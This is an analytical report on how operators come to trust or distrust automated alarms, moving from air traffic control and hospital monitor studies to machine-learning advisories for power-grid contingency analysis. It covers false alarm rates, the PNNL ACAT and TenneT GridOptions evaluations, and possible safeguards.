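In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for a cry-wolf effect among working air traffic controllers, whose computers alert them when two aircraft seem likely to come too close. They examined radar tracks surrounding 497 alerts at five American facilities and classified 47% of the alerts as false. A cry-wolf effect would have led controllers at facilities with more false alerts to ignore more of the true ones or respond to them later. The researchers found neither, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often at those facilities. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

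This study is the best evidence against a simple cry-wolf account, because the alerts were real and the controllers had worked with them for a long time. But it compares only five false alert rates, one for each facility, so it could have missed a modest effect. A controller who turns an aircraft before the alert sounds also has not shown any trust in the alert, so the study is better evidence that false alerts did no harm than that controllers believed the true ones.

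Other field data show how unanswered alerts can be misinterpreted. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts it examined, and that many alerts were very brief. Controllers may have distrusted the alerts, but they may also have dealt with the problem already, or the alerts may have ended before anyone could react. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimates that 62% of conflict alerts between aircraft en route and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances. These estimates depend partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored might count as a nuisance.

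Some systems have much higher false alarm rates. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period at an upper-airspace control centre in West Africa and judged all but two to be false. The finding that a 47% rate did no harm can't be generalized to a system like that. In RC West's problem area, none of about 64 cases was true, which is closer to the West African figure than to the American one.

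### Storm warnings and hospital monitors

Research on tornado warnings in the United States has produced conflicting results. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A decade later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter. Residents' beliefs about the ratio were also unrelated to the actual ratio. Neither study is conclusive, because the first counted casualties and the second relied on people's own accounts of what they did.

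Alarms on hospital patient monitors are often false or clinically unimportant, much like nuisance violations. In a 2015 study, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital and found that about 99% of the clinical alarms on the ordinary ward, and 87% in intensive care, required no action. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when the patient's monitor had produced more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The cry-wolf effect would explain this, but nurses may also have been slower because a patient with many alarms keeps them busier, or because they had just seen that the patient was well.

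Doctors also have trouble interpreting warnings. In a study by Hoffrage and Gigerenzer that Schuler cites, 48 physicians estimated the chance that a patient with a positive test was ill. They were right in 10% of cases when given the information as probabilities, and in 46% when given it as counts of patients. A control room that has kept count of its true and false warnings could present them this way with little effort. "Two of the last 40 warnings of this kind were true" is easier to use than a hit rate and a false alarm rate.

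### What may explain the differences

Independent evidence probably explains much of the difference between the laboratory and radar room results. Controllers watch the aircraft directly and can see a conflict developing, so the alert supplements their own judgment. Dixon and colleagues' students could also check the alerts, but only by hurriedly reading an awkward gauge, and participants in the first chemical plant experiment had nothing to check the alarms against. A grid operator can check RTCA's prediction of a simple overload more easily than its prediction of a voltage collapse, so the controllers are the closer comparison for overloads and the students for voltage collapse.

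Trust also depends on whether people understand why an alarm was false. An air traffic controller who has just told an aircraft to turn knows why software that projects a straight path predicts a conflict. The error is predictable, so it gives the controller no reason to doubt the next alert. Operators can likewise come to recognize false violations from an outdated line rating once someone has traced the cause. But if an engineer clears an unsolved contingency without finding the fault in the model, the operator learns only that the tool fails for no visible reason.

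The consequences also differ. A controller can often resolve a possible conflict by changing one aircraft's course, while a miss could kill hundreds of people, so responding to doubtful alerts makes sense. People are more inclined to silence a system when responding is expensive or disruptive, as it often is with RTCA warnings. Ugarov and colleagues give the example of the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, whose crew had switched off the general alarm before the 2010 explosion so that false alarms would not wake people at night.

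### Students and grid operators

Nearly all of the controlled experiments used students, who had no reputation at stake and no knowledge of the equipment. The difference between the experimental tasks and grid operation is at least as serious a problem. Half of Dixon and colleagues' trials contained a real failure, and Schuler notes that laboratory studies generally make dangerous events more common than they are in practice. People quickly learn what a true alarm looks like when real failures are that frequent, but a grid operator may work for years without seeing a predicted collapse turn out to be real.

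After every trial, the screen also flashed green or red to show the students whether they had been right. Schuler's own experiments indicate that people use this feedback to adjust their behaviour from one trial to the next. Operators get much less feedback, and most of it concerns warnings that proved false. Distrust could therefore build up more steadily in a control room than in the laboratory, where true alarms regularly restore some confidence.

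Other differences suggest that grid operators may cope with false alarms better than many of the experiments' participants did. Operators have training, written procedures, colleagues to consult and a legal duty to keep the grid within its limits, and the professionals in the air traffic study coped with false alerts better than the students did. The experiments' figures, such as a 70% crossover or a response delay of just over a second, are therefore poor guides to a control room. Some of the general patterns are more likely to carry over: repeated false alarms slow people down, a quick way of checking alarms offsets much of the harm, and a heavy workload removes that benefit. No one has yet tested even these patterns with grid operators and a realistic share of false RTCA violations.

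## Machine-learning advisories and the same problem

A machine-learning advisory is a warning, ranking or recommended action that a trained model gives to an operator, who then decides what to do. In a March presentation, Texas RE (2026) described the sequence as new data, a model prediction, operator review and a decision. Operators follow the same steps with RTCA, so their experience with it may indicate how they will treat machine-learning advisories.

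### What is in use and what is research

Few of these tools have reached control rooms. The closest to contingency analysis is GridOptions at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and large parts of Germany. It looks for overloads expected in the next 24 hours and suggests ways to avoid them by switching equipment in substations. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in a transmission control room. It uses an optimisation program to search for several different good plans, so it resembles a machine-learning advisory mainly in how operators use it. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), it still runs separately from the control room's other decision tools.

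The Swiss grid operator describes a tool that decides how much control energy (reserve power that keeps generation and demand in balance) the grid needs and activates it automatically (Swissgrid, 2026). Operators keep an overview but don't approve each activation, and the tool does not test contingencies.

American grid operators are more tentative. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) says such systems can give its operators real-time recommendations. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT is working with MIT on planning studies for new grid connections. PJM (2024) concluded from its own experiments that the potential of AI "will not be fully realized overnight".

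EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents a language-model assistant called aLLarMa, which answers plain-English questions about alarms and now suggests basic actions. Anyone can try an early version online, which covers a single substation. EPRI is also developing an assistant with a contingency analysis agent, but it is for planning engineers.

The largest claims about speed also concern planning. POWER Magazine's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that in July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 research projects under its Genesis Mission, several of them on grid operations. In the same article, Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory said that trained grid models had run studies up to a thousand times faster than before. R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS* describes the application as screening thousands of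 sites where data centres might connect. If the model misjudges a site, engineers have months to find the error, whereas control-room operators might have minutes to catch one.

Research on contingency analysis mostly uses small test grids. *A Diffusion-based Generative Machine Learning Paradigm for Dynamic Contingency Screening* (2025) tests only the loss of single lines, not of transformers or generators. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control* describes a project that compares trained models with a power-flow solver from the grid operators TenneT and 50Hertz. The project's final aim is a recommender for the control room.

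### How a trained model can predict an outage

A power-flow program solves the grid's equations again for each contingency. A trained model has learned from many solved cases how results depend on the state of the grid, so it can predict them almost instantly. Most such models need training data for each outage, so a long contingency list requires a lot of it.

*AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (Rahman, Qin and Kekatos, 2026) avoids this burden by training one network on the intact grid and applying it repeatedly until its answer stops changing. A simple calculation with the three parallel lines, which together carry 180 MW, shows how a model of the intact grid can predict an outage. To find what happens if line 1 trips, the calculation keeps line 1 in place but adds an imaginary transfer equal to whatever line 1 carries, so the real 180 MW has to use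 the other two lines.

Line 1 starts at 60 MW. Adding 60 MW raises the total to 240 MW, which puts 80 MW on line 1. Adding 80 MW instead raises the total to 260 MW, which puts 86.7 MW on line 1. The figures settle at 90 MW on every line, which is correct for lines 2 and 3.

Rahman and colleagues also derived conditions under which their calculation must converge, and these held for every contingency they tested on a 118-bus grid. The calculation usually reached an accurate answer in only a few rounds. This guarantee of convergence is useful, but it doesn't ensure that the real grid would settle after the outage.

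### Errors that carry over, and one that disappears from view

A model trained on RTCA results can learn RTCA's mistakes. If an outdated rating makes RTCA report the same false overload for months, the model will learn to give the same false warning. Once staff correct the rating, RTCA will stop reporting the false overload on its next run, but the model might keep reporting it until someone retrains it.

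How long the error lasts depends on what the model predicts. If it predicts flows and voltages, as Rahman and colleagues' network does, other software can compare them with the latest ratings. The model in *Severity-Aware Minimum Security Sets for Accelerated Preventive SCOPF Using Machine Learning* (2026) directly predicts which contingencies and limits will constrain generation dispatch, so its predictions could be out of date if a rating changes after training.

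Unusual network layouts are a harder problem. Before the Wyoming disturbance, seven 230 kV lines in the area were already out of service. A grid with 200 lines has about 2.3 trillion possible combinations of seven outages, so no training set can include more than a tiny fraction of them. *PhyPro-FM* (2026) argues that giving a model the network map as one more fixed input is not enough. Many researchers now use graph neural networks, which can apply what they have learned to unseen layouts, but it is hard to know in advance how well they will do so on the worst day of the year. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns of erratic decisions in emergencies that the training data represent poorly.

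A trained model may also give an answer where a power-flow solver would fail visibly. In the earlier example of a load at the end of two lines, losing one line left a voltage of 0.920 at a load of 0.9 and 0.859 at a load of 1.1. Above a load of 1.25, there was no solution. If a model trained only on solved cases extends this trend in a straight line, it will predict about 0.74 at a load of 1.5. The operator would see a serious low voltage and might plan to correct it after the outage, but the voltage would collapse before anyone could act.

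### Sixty false alarms an hour

Suppose a model screens 5,000 contingencies every five minutes with a specificity of 99.9%, meaning it wrongly flags one harmless case in 1,000. If nearly all the cases are harmless, it produces about 5 false alarms a run, 60 an hour and 1,440 a day. If five contingencies in a run are harmful and the model catches them all, half its warnings are true. If only one is harmful and the model catches it, one warning in six is true.

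The model would need a specificity of about 99.998% to get down to one false alarm an hour. Many of the 60 would probably be repeats, because the model tends to repeat an error while conditions stay the same. The operator would see the same five false rows all day, much as with RTCA.

A power flow can remove many of these alarms before the operator sees them. The table compares single outages with all possible pairs, on the assumption that the control room's software can solve 5,000 cases in five minutes.

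| | Single outages | Pairs of outages |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 5,000 | 12,497,500 |
| Time to solve every case by power flow | 5 minutes | 8.7 days |
| False flags at 99.9% specificity | 5 | About 12,500 |
| Time to check the false flags by power flow | 0.3 seconds | 12.5 minutes |

The trained model saves little time on single outages, since RTCA can already solve the whole list. It is more useful for pairs of outages and for studies that cover many possible forecasts of wind and load, because it makes these otherwise impossible tasks manageable.

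However, the power flow only checks the cases that the trained model flags. If one pair in 10,000 is harmful and the trained model catches 99% of them, it misses about 12 harmful pairs, and nothing in the procedure would find them. The check also uses the control room's own network model, so it will correct the trained model's errors in approximating the power flow but will confirm a false violation caused by a wrong rating.

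### One participant and seven scenarios

PNNL tested ACAT, a machine-learning assistant for contingency analysis, in its replica control room. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) describes the pilot, which had one participant. ACAT used a neural network to recommend ways to clear RTCA violations. It was at an early stage, and its developers had trained it on a single 118-bus grid with a fixed layout.

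The participant worked through seven scenarios over three part-days, each once with ACAT and once with only the operating procedures. After every trial he rated his trust on a five-point scale, on items such as reliability, technical competence and faith. He also rated his workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. A chest harness recorded the variation in time between his heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental workload rises. The researchers measured how long he took, how much he changed on the grid, and whether any violations remained.

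In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every component of trust. His average ratings in those five ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. His heartbeat data suggested a higher workload with ACAT in three scenarios and a lower workload in one, while the data for the others were mixed or unusable. He rated his own workload about the same with both. He was generally slower with ACAT, but the difference was not statistically significant.

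He had sound reasons for his low ratings. ACAT identified equipment by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation. It often recommended load shedding, which is a last resort, but he solved every scenario without shedding load. It never suggested switching a line or starting an idle generator. He also said he had not used ACAT long enough to know how reliable it was.

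In two scenarios he needed smaller changes to the grid with ACAT than without it, but he trusted it less than the procedures. He had already solved one of these scenarios without ACAT, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In the hardest scenario the contingency analysis program failed to converge, which is when independent advice might be most welcome. He cleared the violations with ACAT available, but still rated the procedures much higher.

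Repeating the scenarios produced more measurements of one person but no evidence about other operators. The participant was also new to the grid and its procedures, and the trials were too short to show how trust would develop over months. The pilot is therefore useful as a method for combining ratings, physiological data and results on the grid. It also collected specific complaints that developers could address.

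### What followed the pilot

The same PNNL research programme later supported Anderson and colleagues' account of how operators respond to RTCA violations. The account describes which remedies operators try first, so a developer could use it to avoid some of ACAT's faults.

TenneT's evaluation went further in one respect by testing a tool in actual use with its entire user group of eight senior operators. Each worked through 11 set tasks in the control room. Four completed all of them without help, and none failed a task. Three then used the tool freely and gave it 91.7 out of 100 for usability and the lowest possible score for workload. Two of those three had been among the best at the set tasks, so their scores may be more favorable than the whole group's would have been.

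All eight answered a questionnaire on trust and acceptance, and their average score was 69.2 out of 100. This is much more favourable than the PNNL result, but the two can't be compared directly. TenneT's questions also covered general attitudes to AI tools, and GridOptions works on problems hours ahead, when operators have time to study a plan. Viebahn and colleagues point out that the tool never gave poorer advice during the test. The test therefore cannot show whether the operators would have noticed such advice.

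Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a version of GridOptions that operators could steer. After an unplanned outage, for example, an operator could limit its search to one region and five minutes. They argue that showing evidence for and against several options already reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on GridOptions. This is plausible, but the paper only presents interface designs and does not measure reliance experimentally.

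### Reasons to expect the same history

A machine-learning advisory tool would serve the same operators and use the same data, and real emergencies would be just as rare. Operators who want extreme consistency from RTCA will want it from a trained model too, and they will have just as little chance to learn which of its warnings were true.

Trained models also need upkeep. When a company builds a line, someone has to update the network model, and the advisory may need retraining too. If a vendor does the retraining, the control room could wait months for a correction, as some companies have for network model updates. PJM's paper lists five needs a company must meet to deploy AI and sustain it long term.

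Retraining could even build operators' mistaken expectations into the software. Suppose a company had trained a model to sort real warnings from false ones, using the offline studies that cleared RC West's 64 unsolved contingencies. Every example from that area would have been labeled harmless. The model could well have labeled the next warning harmless too, faster than the staff dismissed it and without an engineer checking it.

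### Reasons to expect something different

A trained model can give each warning a probability of being true, which RTCA doesn't do. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 warnings rated at 20% turn out to be real. An operator could then treat a 20% warning differently from a 90% one.

A model can be well calibrated across a whole grid but poorly calibrated in one area. Suppose it gives 1,000 warnings at 50% probability, and 500 are true. In one area 480 of 800 are true (60%), while in another only 20 of 200 are (10%). Operators in the second area would soon learn to ignore the stated probability. Developers would also usually calibrate the model against power-flow results, so its 50% would mean an even chance that the simulation shows a violation, which is not quite the same as an even chance of a violation on the real grid.

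A model can also abstain when conditions are too far from its training data. Abstaining would mislead the operator less than an unfounded voltage estimate, but if the model abstained on 1% of 5,000 contingencies, the operator would get 50 blank results a run. These would resemble unsolved contingencies, and operators might come to regard them the same way. It would be better to send these cases to the power-flow program automatically and show the operator only the ones it can't solve.

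The new tools may also be easier to believe than RTCA, because a language-model assistant can give a fluent explanation, whereas a row in RTCA's table gives a percentage. In its slides, EPRI says that aLLarMa's design keeps operating data separate from the language model and eliminates hallucinations (false statements the model makes up), but it gives no measured error rate. The assistant offers longer explanations to novices, who are least able to tell when one is wrong.

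Automation makes checking even harder. Swissgrid says it developed its tool partly because real-time operation is too complex for people to analyse. If so, the operators who keep an overview can notice a bad outcome but can't check most individual decisions.

Whether distrust or excessive trust is the greater danger probably depends on what the tool gives the operator. Operators are likely to be as sceptical of frequent warnings that call for expensive action as they are of RTCA's. They are more likely to place too much trust in an all-clear or a complete plan that seems to work, as happened with PacifiCorp's clear screen before the Wyoming disturbance. The same operator could easily make both mistakes with the same tool. Neither the PNNL pilot nor TenneT's evaluation deliberately gave operators convincing but wrong advice, so there is little direct evidence on excessive trust.

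AI also poses a danger that has little to do with any one operator's trust. In thousands of simulations of a grid, RAND researchers found that performance began to decline as more of the grid's operators acquired AI. Operators with AI chose from a wider range of actions, which those without it struggled to interpret. Wyoming's control rooms had a similar difficulty with one protection scheme in 2025, though no AI was involved.

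### Safeguards and how far anyone has tested them

In a silent trial, the model runs on live data but operators don't see its output. For single outages, staff can compare every prediction with RTCA with little extra work. Measuring the miss rate takes much longer. A model would have to catch about 300 different harmful cases in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of them. An area with one new harmful condition a week would need almost six years to produce that many, so developers would have to add simulated cases. A silent trial also can't show how operators will respond to the model's advice. The published evaluations of ACAT and GridOptions both tested advice that operators could see.

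A company could publish false alarm rates by area, so that a good average doesn't hide a local problem. If all five false alarms in the earlier example came from one area with 50 contingencies, the model would wrongly flag 10% of the cases there, while its overall specificity stayed at 99.9%. The company could also give the rates as counts, which doctors found easier to interpret, but nobody appears to have tried this with a grid advisory.

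Power-flow verification has been tested the most, at least as a calculation. ACAT's participant could test a plan in a study program before carrying it out, and in some scenarios he made more checks when he had a recommendation to confirm, which took time. In one trial with ACAT, he found a plan that cleared every violation in the study program, but he skipped a step on the simulated live grid because he was sure fewer actions would be enough, and violations remained. Verification therefore has to cover the actions the operator takes, including any changes to the plan.

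Speed is a constraint when a program has to compare many plans. NESO, the British system operator, found that AC power flow was still too slow for optimising the network's layout within the day. The faster DC approximation was adequate for overloads, but it can't rule out a voltage collapse. Checking one plan is much less work than searching for it, so the control room could use the DC approximation to find a plan and AC power flow to check it.

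Software can also log each time an operator overrides the advice. The log is useful only if someone later establishes whether the operator or the advice was right. It should also include accepted advice, because an operator who accepts everything leaves no overrides, however bad some of the advice is. PNNL's pilot recorded every action in the simulator and could compare the results with and without ACAT, so such a record is feasible in a laboratory. In a live control room, companies would have the same legal reason to avoid keeping one as they have with RTCA.

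Finally, a company can assign each persistent fault to one person, with a deadline to fix it or explain why not. This matters more for a trained model because the cause may lie in the measurements, the network model or the training, and the three teams may each assume that another is responsible. The nearest equivalent is RC West's planned review of its operators' notes, which concerns RTCA rather than a trained model.
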